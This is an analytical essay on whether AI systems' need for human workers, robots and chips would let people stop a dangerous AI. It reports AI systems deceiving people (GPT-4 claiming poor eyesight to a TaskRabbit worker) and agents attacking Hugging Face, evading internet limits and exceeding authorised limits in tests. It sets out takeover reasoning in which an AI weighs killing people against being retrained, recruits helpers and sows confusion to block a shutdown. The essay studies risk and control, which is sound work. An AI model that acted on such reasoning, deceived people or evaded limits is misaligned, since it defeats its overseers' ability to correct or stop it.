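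Most of these robots were not doing the kind of work that keeps AI running. Over 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half went into entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, about 4,000 robots between them. The research firm Smart Analytics Global, cited by GDN Online (2026), counted only 19,100 robots in the same period. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives the same total as Smart Analytics Global but says that more than 70 per cent went to industrial and commercial uses. The two breakdowns may differ because "commercial" can include a robot that greets visitors at a theme park. Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as at the trial stage in its third-quarter figures.

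One of the better-documented trials is at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that 15 humanoid robots there load parts into machines. In a year they handled more than 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98 per cent. Each part takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. A skilled worker could have loaded 60,000 parts in about 250 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work. At a 98 per cent success rate, a robot working at this pace would fail about every half hour, so somebody has to be nearby.

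BMW had a similar experience in the United States. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a robot called Figure 02 worked there for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts. It did only this job, in an area BMW had prepared for it, while the people around it switched between tasks and dealt with anything unexpected.

Robots do worse at unfamiliar manual work. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes 15 chores, including opening doors and peeling an orange, that the roboticist Benjie Holson set the field as a challenge in September 2025. Within four months, much sooner than Holson expected, the company Physical Intelligence had shown a robot doing ten of them. But the robot succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, and it took four to ten times as long as a person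 on nearly all the tasks. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, the researchers had guided it through the movement 176 times. Holson issued a harder list in January 2026, including making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, no one seemed to have announced a solution to any of the new tasks.

Humanoid robots have progressed quickly in other respects. The fastest humanoid at Beijing's robot games took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* reports that the average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000). But running on a flat track is weak evidence of the ability to do repair work, because the ground doesn't move or change shape when a robot touches it.

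A shortage of training data may also ease. City News Service puts the world's usable recordings of robots handling things at about 500,000 hours, while a general-purpose model needs tens of millions. If the 38,000 humanoids shipped by September each recorded 1,000 hours a year, they would produce 38 million hours annually. Much of that would be repetitive, and recordings of robots dancing would do little to teach them wiring, but the shortage could still shrink quickly.

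### When AI might manage without people

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone. Her test is whether the systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

This is a much harder test than staying switched on for a while. At first the systems might make room for more copies by shrinking themselves or improving their code. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They might also have to survive events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Whether they passed would also depend on what people had let AI operate, because an AI that knew everything about power stations would still fail if people had been running them all by hand when they died.

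In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate chaired by Clara Collier, Cotra and Lee give very different forecasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. His median forecast is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Neither forecast comes from a formal model. Lee relies largely on his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which took much longer to spread than he had expected. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent and companies to automate physical and mental work at the same time.

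#### Hands and the software that controls them

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. Collier mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots may lack the sensors even to record the touch signals they would need to learn from. She also gives the usual reply, that other sensors could make up for this, much as self-driving cars add radar and laser scanners to their cameras.

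One way to separate the two problems is to have a person control the robot remotely. If the robot can then do the job, its body is good enough. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently operated remotely by people, which supports Cotra's view at least for bartending. Hindustan Times adds that OpenAI's Astra, a model not designed for robotics, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. According to the same article, the best robot hands now match human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch. It is unclear how much repair work needs such sensitivity, and Lee himself says people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsier hands.

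#### Repairs and numbers

Lee puts at least as much weight on durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Robots that wear out quickly also create repair work. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks down. If fixing it and making the spare parts takes 20 hours of robot labour, 80 hours are left for other work, but if it takes 100 hours, none are left. A company can profit from robots that would never meet Cotra's test, as long as people do the repairs.

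Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years after a good, durable prototype exists to put between 100 million and a billion robots to work. Cotra asked him whether a clear trend of yearly doubling would be worth extrapolating. If shipments doubled every year from about 60,000 in 2026, about 120 million robots would have been built by the end of 2036, which is within Lee's range. But Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about half a million in 2030, which implies growth of only about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, about 30 million would have been built by the end of 2036, including any that had worn out. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it gets going, but he doubts that anyone can predict reliability in the same way, because Waymo's cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly about ten years ago and the remaining errors took years to reduce.

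#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that no manual contains. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating such workers is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by reading, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

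Data centres have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In Lablup's cluster, a storage problem appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, not in tests on two to four. Five organisations had to pool their data to find the cause. This fits Lee's view that important knowledge comes from running the real system. It also fits Cotra's view, because the organisations found the cause in measurements that an AI could have read.

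Her first answer depends on AI being present while the experts are still working, and her second depends on AI having time to make mistakes. If people disappeared suddenly, the systems would have to learn to make chips before their existing ones wore out. Judging by IBM's failure rates, they might have a few years to do so, provided they had already secured a supply of electricity.

#### Whether automation would pay

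Collier and Cotra think the profits from automating chip plants would be enormous, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Attempts to build plants in the United States have also run into a shortage of trained workers. Lee is less sure about the profits, because if a plant without people ran no faster, its owner would save only wages. He also suspects that the industry has already automated most of the routine tasks. But Cotra is mainly talking about building more plants, which a lack of skilled people could delay even if the existing plants ran as fast as they could.

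Companies have less incentive to replace human workers further up the supply chain. For most jobs, Lee expects them to use cheap, specialised machines for 95 to 99 per cent of the work and pay a person to do the rest, such as setting a box of parts next to a robot arm. Replacing that last person might require a far more expensive robot. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually take over these remaining tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Lee's argument seems strong for profit-seeking companies, which have no reason to pay for complete independence from people, but it would not apply to a misaligned AI that wanted independence for its own sake.

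#### Routes other than robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine very intelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny self-copying machines partly based on biology, and she doesn't give this a very low probability. Lee doesn't rule it out, but compares it with building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. A comparable breakthrough could take decades. There is little evidence on either side, so forecasts depend almost entirely on how fast people expect such systems to make discoveries.

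### How few people would be enough

AI could come close to self-sufficiency while still needing some people. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, in which millions of robots do most of the physical work and a thousand or so people without special skills do the few remaining tasks, wearing cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that something like this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, though he says the number could be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions.

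Lee's first estimate of how many people AI would need in this future is about the same as Cotra's guess for today's AI, which is tens of millions. His number is high because the work is spread out, and a worker in one place can't cover for one on another continent. For example, somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there jams, and somebody else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

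The number of workers needed depends heavily on the number of sites. Globaia's atlas lists 394, and 25 people at each would make fewer than 10,000, in line with Cotra's figure. But a list of critical sites leaves out most of the roads, cables and parts suppliers that connect them. The workers would also need food, housing and medicine, which other people or more machines would have to provide. Lee seems to count everyone needed to keep such a society going, while Cotra mainly counts those who do tasks that robots can't, which probably explains part of the gap between their figures.

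The two agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would look for better robot hands, rising production and software that works in unfamiliar surroundings. She would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated for a couple of years. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. They differ about specialised machines. Cotra counts any machine that takes over a task in the AI supply chain as progress, whereas Lee would see rapid growth in fixed robot arms and driverless lorries, with few humanoids, as a sign that people were still essential.

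Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he was wrong. Shipments rose rapidly in 2026, but robots that dance or guide visitors are weak evidence that people are becoming less necessary. A better measure would be how much work the robots do. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a measure of this kind proposed by AgiBot, the largest maker. The formula multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work on their own, then adjusts for how their output compares with a benchmark for the task.

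Cotra most wants a detailed map of the AI supply chain that shows how many people it needs and how that number changes. She would worry well before the number reached zero, because if a few thousand people were enough, an AI might keep itself running by coercing a small group or finding willing helpers.

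## Whether that dependence lets people stop a system

An AI that still needs tens of millions of workers isn't necessarily under their control. To stop it, they would have to know that it had become dangerous, agree to stop serving it, and bear the loss when it was shut down.

### Why an AI would keep people alive

An AI's dependence on people is most reassuring when the feared danger is the most dramatic one, that the AI kills everyone without warning. Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, replies that the AI would lose too, because nobody would run the power stations, replace broken parts or make new GPUs. The group estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years.

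A very intelligent system might work out how to do all this itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. AI Impacts thinks that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. An AI that cared about the future would therefore have a strong reason to leave people alive, at least until it had practised. AI Impacts grants that the argument doesn't cover a system without long-term goals, though such a system would have less reason to seek power. It also grants that some intelligent beings destroy themselves along with others.

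An AI's dependence on people deters it least when they are about to stop it, because the deterrent depends on what the AI expects to happen if it behaves well. Suppose it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of keeping itself going after killing everyone. If it thinks behaving well gives it a 95 per cent chance of surviving with its goals intact, killing people would be foolish. But if it is 90 per cent sure that its developers are about to retrain it, behaving well gives it only a 10 per cent chance, and killing everyone looks better.

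One reader of the essay agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. The reader complained that the essay never considers how an AI would try to reduce its dependence on people, and so misses obvious methods. An AI could have its owners stockpile spare chips, for example. It could also learn to run chip plants and power stations openly, at its owners' request. This wouldn't necessarily alarm anyone, because companies have commercial reasons to automate them.

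### Control over where AI is used

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a check that comes before any strike. They distinguish what a system can do from its power to change its surroundings. A model may become more capable in a laboratory, but it gains power only when a bank, hospital or army connects it to something. They expect such organisations to move slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and to trust a system with large tasks only after it has succeeded at small ones. People can also control a system without approving everything it does, for instance by limiting its permissions or fitting automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

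They doubt that competition will make everyone reckless. Uber and Cruise gave up on self-driving cars after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

Armies show how slowly some organisations change. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) writes that as a company commander he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People operate and guard the equipment, and most of it is not connected to the internet. Even the drones now sold as "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots, and crews have to launch them. The US Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

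Steckler accepts that a superintelligent system might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he considers a military takeover improbable because it would have to overcome so many. If there were five, and an AI had an independent 30 per cent chance of overcoming each, it would overcome all of them about once in 400 attempts. But if the same skill, such as persuading officials, worked against them all, the overall chance could be close to 30 per cent. Steckler's argument is also about force, and even an army that an AI couldn't defeat would need an order before it shut down a data centre.

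Control over deployment is a better safeguard than the threat of a strike, because people can use it before they rely on a system. It is weakest against a system that behaves well on small tasks and badly on large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of deception as a technical problem that researchers can study and reduce. Organisations also adopt some systems faster than armies do. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to write most code changes while the share that people reviewed fell.

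### Directing people instead of destroying them

An AI that can't survive without human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still tell them what to do, so its dependence wouldn't necessarily give them a say in its decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to use people in this way until it no longer needs them.

AI Impacts thought this would be harder than it sounds, because the AI would have to persuade or enslave everyone with a relevant skill, across many countries and political views. But most people who keep AI running don't need persuading. They do it for a wage, and a lorry driver delivering diesel to a data centre has no reason to ask who ordered it. Few of these workers know which models their work supports.

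AI systems have already got people to do things for them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, in a test before GPT-4's release, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep software out of a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is designed for AI agents to hire people. Agents can post paid errands, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, and people apply to do them. Far more people signed up than found work. Pulak Mehta examined 303 tasks from the site that month and found that only 99 had come in through the channels that software uses, so people had probably typed in most of the rest. Some tasks were plainly improper, including impersonating someone and getting round identity checks, and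 these typically paid about $25 a worker. The Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered his services there and earned nothing.

The site is therefore weak evidence that AI agents employ many people now, but better evidence that they would find willing workers, since so many people signed up knowing that the customer might be a machine. An AI with access to a company's email and accounts could also order repairs from an ordinary contractor, without using a special website.

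### How many people would have to refuse

Workers who wanted to stop a system would have to refuse together, and the fewer of them it needed, the more would have to join in. If a million people had the necessary skills and anyone who didn't refuse would help, the figures would be:

| Workers the system needs, out of a million | Share who must refuse |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | Just over 50% |
| 100,000 | Just over 90% |
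| 10,000 | Just over 99% |
| 1,000 | Just over 99.9% |

If 99 per cent of a million people refused to help a system that needed only a thousand, it would still have ten times as many helpers as it required. Estimates of how many people AI will need in future range from about a thousand to hundreds of millions, so the number matters for control long before anyone builds self-sufficient AI.

This arithmetic understates people's power to stop a system when few people can do a job it needs. If a control room has 20 engineers and can't operate with fewer than 15, six of them can close it by refusing to work. An AI would also need enough helpers in every essential trade at once. If it needed 100 trades and had an independent 95 per cent chance of staffing each, its chance of staffing them all would be less than 1 per cent. But some gaps would not hurt it for years. Existing chips would keep working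 without chip engineers, for example, and the AI could use that time to train or recruit replacements.

Some strikes in essential services have succeeded and others have failed. In May 1974 power workers in Northern Ireland cut the electricity supply during a general strike, and the province's government fell after two weeks. The British army could not run the power stations without their engineers. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out. The government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept most flights going with supervisors, military controllers and the staff who had stayed at work. The power workers were harder to replace and had strong local support. Both groups knew whom they were striking against and what they wanted, but people facing a deceptive AI might disagree about whether they had a reason to strike.

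Power workers who want to stop an AI may also find that the grid feeding its data centre feeds a hospital. Unless they can disconnect the data centre alone, they have to weigh visible harm to patients against a danger from the AI that they can't see.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes using AI's need for chips to stop it without a strike. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he argues that nobody could simply switch off a clever AI. He wants a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. Because people can copy freely available models without limit and strip out their safeguards, he thinks manufacturers have to build the stop mechanism into the chips. A few people could then stop a system without the cooperation of thousands. Replacing the existing chips would take years, though,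 and everyone would have to trust whoever held the code.

### What it would cost people to stop

People also come to depend on an AI that depends on them. They should stop a suspect system if the probability that it is dangerous, multiplied by the harm they would prevent, is greater than the harm that stopping it would cause. Suppose the harm prevented would be 1,000 times as great as the harm from a short pause. Then people should pause the system if they think the probability of danger is above 0.1 per cent. If hospitals, banks and farms later rely on the system so heavily that a pause does 200 times as much harm, that threshold rises to 20 per cent. By then it may also be harder to tell whether the system is dangerous. In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described how a world with very many fast, expert AI systems could become hard for people to understand,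 especially once AI also decided how to use AI.

People can partly control how much they would lose by stopping a system. A hospital that keeps paper forms and practises using them loses less when its computers fail. Firms can buy from two suppliers, and a developer can keep an older model ready to replace a new one. These preparations cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a firm that skips them can undercut its rivals. Regulators could require everyone to make them, as they require banks to hold reserves.

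The argument from dependence would also fail if AI became self-sufficient. Even if that is decades away, as Lee expects, people's ability to stop a system could weaken long before then, because the harm from doing without it may grow faster than its need for workers falls.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate if things get bad enough. If AI could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and those that still did might lose out to competitors that didn't.

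A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has an interest in citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If it instead got nine-tenths of its revenue from AI companies, it could neglect its citizens without running short of money, as some oil-rich governments do. It would also have more reason to listen to the companies, which could use their money to shape public opinion. Kulveit and his co-authors stress such links between institutions because people usually repair a failure in one by using another. For example, voters can restrain a company through the law, but only while their votes still influence the government.

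Their argument doesn't require AI to be self-sufficient. AI could still need a few million technicians even if everyone else had lost the power to withhold anything that mattered. Those technicians might not use their power on behalf of the rest.

Some critics ask why people would let this happen if their AI systems really served them. A person with a loyal and very capable adviser could ask whether she was losing influence and what to do about it. This would help people who had failed to see the danger. But the courier who distrusts his app already understands what is happening and can't afford to stop alone. An adviser could help him only if it also helped couriers act together, and their employers would have advisers too.

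Influence doesn't always depend on work. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid labour but vote in large numbers, and governments try not to offend them. People who own shares in AI companies would also keep some control without working. Kulveit and his co-authors can reply that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on the working population. Nobody has seen whether voting and property rights would last if governments hardly needed anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that if AI spreads over decades, societies will have time to adjust their laws, as they did after industrialisation.

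The argument is hard to test because a slow loss of influence has no obvious starting point, but it has entered the debate about what to do with AI even if AI turns out to be safe. In early December 2026, Zvi wrote in the AI newsletter *AI #197* that many people now reject handing the future over to AI, but that the pressure to do so would be very strong once anybody had built a superintelligence. He thinks every known alternative would then look worse in some way.

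### Attempts to stop real systems

OpenAI's GPT-4o was known for its warm and often flattering manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so despite further protests. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. The share was low partly because most users no longer had access, and since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, it could still mean several hundred thousand people.

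OpenAI kept GPT-4o in use for six more months because people liked it, and they liked it partly because OpenAI had trained it on their approval. The model had no known plan to stay in use. The delay was not harmless, since several families had by then sued OpenAI, claiming that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. Even so, the case is only mildly worrying, because OpenAI could switch the model off whenever it chose and did so once most customers had moved to something else. The protesters could affect OpenAI's income and reputation, but they had no control over the servers.

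In 2026 OpenAI halted or delayed work on its models several times for safety reasons. It discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face the week before. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it later paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in another training run got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training and other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it didn't reliably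 stay within its authorised limits in tests.

| What OpenAI stopped | Main cost | The system's part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 (reversed within days) | Angry customers | Users had grown attached to it |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Protests from a small share of users | The same |
| Some training, August 2026 | Two weeks' delay, longer for the largest run | Its agents' conduct prompted the pause |
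| Tool use by its best models, September 2026 | Delayed research and products | An agent had evaded its limits |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A lost product launch | It exceeded its limits in tests |

OpenAI decided on the pause in every case, and no technician had to refuse to work. The pauses therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about control over deployment, but provide very little evidence about whether workers could stop a system against its owner's wishes. The models' behaviour prompted the pauses of 2026, but the models apparently did nothing to prevent them.

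These were also fairly easy cases. OpenAI could go on selling older models, so its customers lost little. It paused only after agents had broken rules outside the company, and a more careful system might not have given it that warning. The interruption was short, too. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that by the second half of November OpenAI had released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. By then it had also announced that it would let some outside evaluators work inside the company. That may help others learn sooner when a pause is necessary, but OpenAI would still decide whether to pause.

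Outsiders disagree about who would step in if a company couldn't or wouldn't stop its AI. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the security entrepreneur Zack Korman said he expected smaller disasters to come first and give people time to react. Shapira objected that Korman was imagining somebody with a big red button at every AI company, and that he couldn't see any such person. Korman answered that another company could raise the alarm, and that if OpenAI then found it could no longer stop its AI, the US president could order a drone strike. OpenAI did press a button of that kind in 2026, which partly supports Korman, but it still controlled its machines. A president ordering a strike would need to know which data centres to hit and be sure that no copies were running elsewhere.

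### Christiano on why shutting AI down is hard

Paul Christiano took up this problem in November 2026, in the second of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, "Staying in control of self-improving AI" (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September but spoke only for himself.

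Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. Many people might die, but his definition doesn't require it. An AI that still needed people could take over in this sense. He thinks AI systems would have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, controlling drones and robots, and inventing weapons.

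*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the expert expects a system resisting control to recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. He says that if a government took drastic steps to shut AI down, the system could create confusion about what was happening, and ordinary people might be unable to tell whether an AI had gone wrong or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI for its own ends.

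This confusion would undermine joint refusal. An engineer might get an order to disconnect a large data centre, then a message, apparently from her manager, that the order is a forgery. On the news, one politician calls the shutdown a coup and another says it is overdue. Even if she is willing to stop a dangerous AI, she may decide to wait for confirmation. The power stays on while she waits, so the AI wouldn't have to win her over. It wouldn't have to invent the dispute either, since governments and companies really might abuse AI, and some people would object to a shutdown for good reasons.

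She could ask an expert, but the expert may depend on AI too. In October, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reported Christiano's prediction that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would need AI systems to review other AI systems. In his third lecture, he said that models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so good test results may not show how a system will behave in use.

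Rivalry makes stopping even harder. Christiano said that people, companies and countries would run risks by not using AI while others did (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He told Dwarkesh Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides AI has become too dangerous to continue after an adversary has already obtained the technology. If the United States stopped at that point, the adversary's systems would keep running.

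He would therefore slow down before a shutdown becomes necessary. He fears that AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, too quickly for people to build the institutions needed to stop it. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in the third lecture. He wants companies to stop training larger and smarter models until they have better security and governments have better ways to judge the risk. He would let them keep the AI they already have, so the pause would sacrifice far less than a general shutdown.

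How urgent this is depends on his forecasts, which he describes as subjective opinion. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and that without a slowdown the chance of superintelligence in that time was about one in three. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. Part of his evidence is a test built from freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of these acceptably a year earlier and about 40 per cent by November. He also cited three METR researchers who spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion about the pace of progress, but couldn't publish the results.

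The freelance test is good evidence of rapid progress in work people do at a computer, but much weaker evidence that an AI could defeat a government. The soldiers and helicopters Steckler mentions would still exist, but they protect people only if someone gives the right order and enough of those who receive it believe it. Christiano expects an AI to attack this chain of command first.
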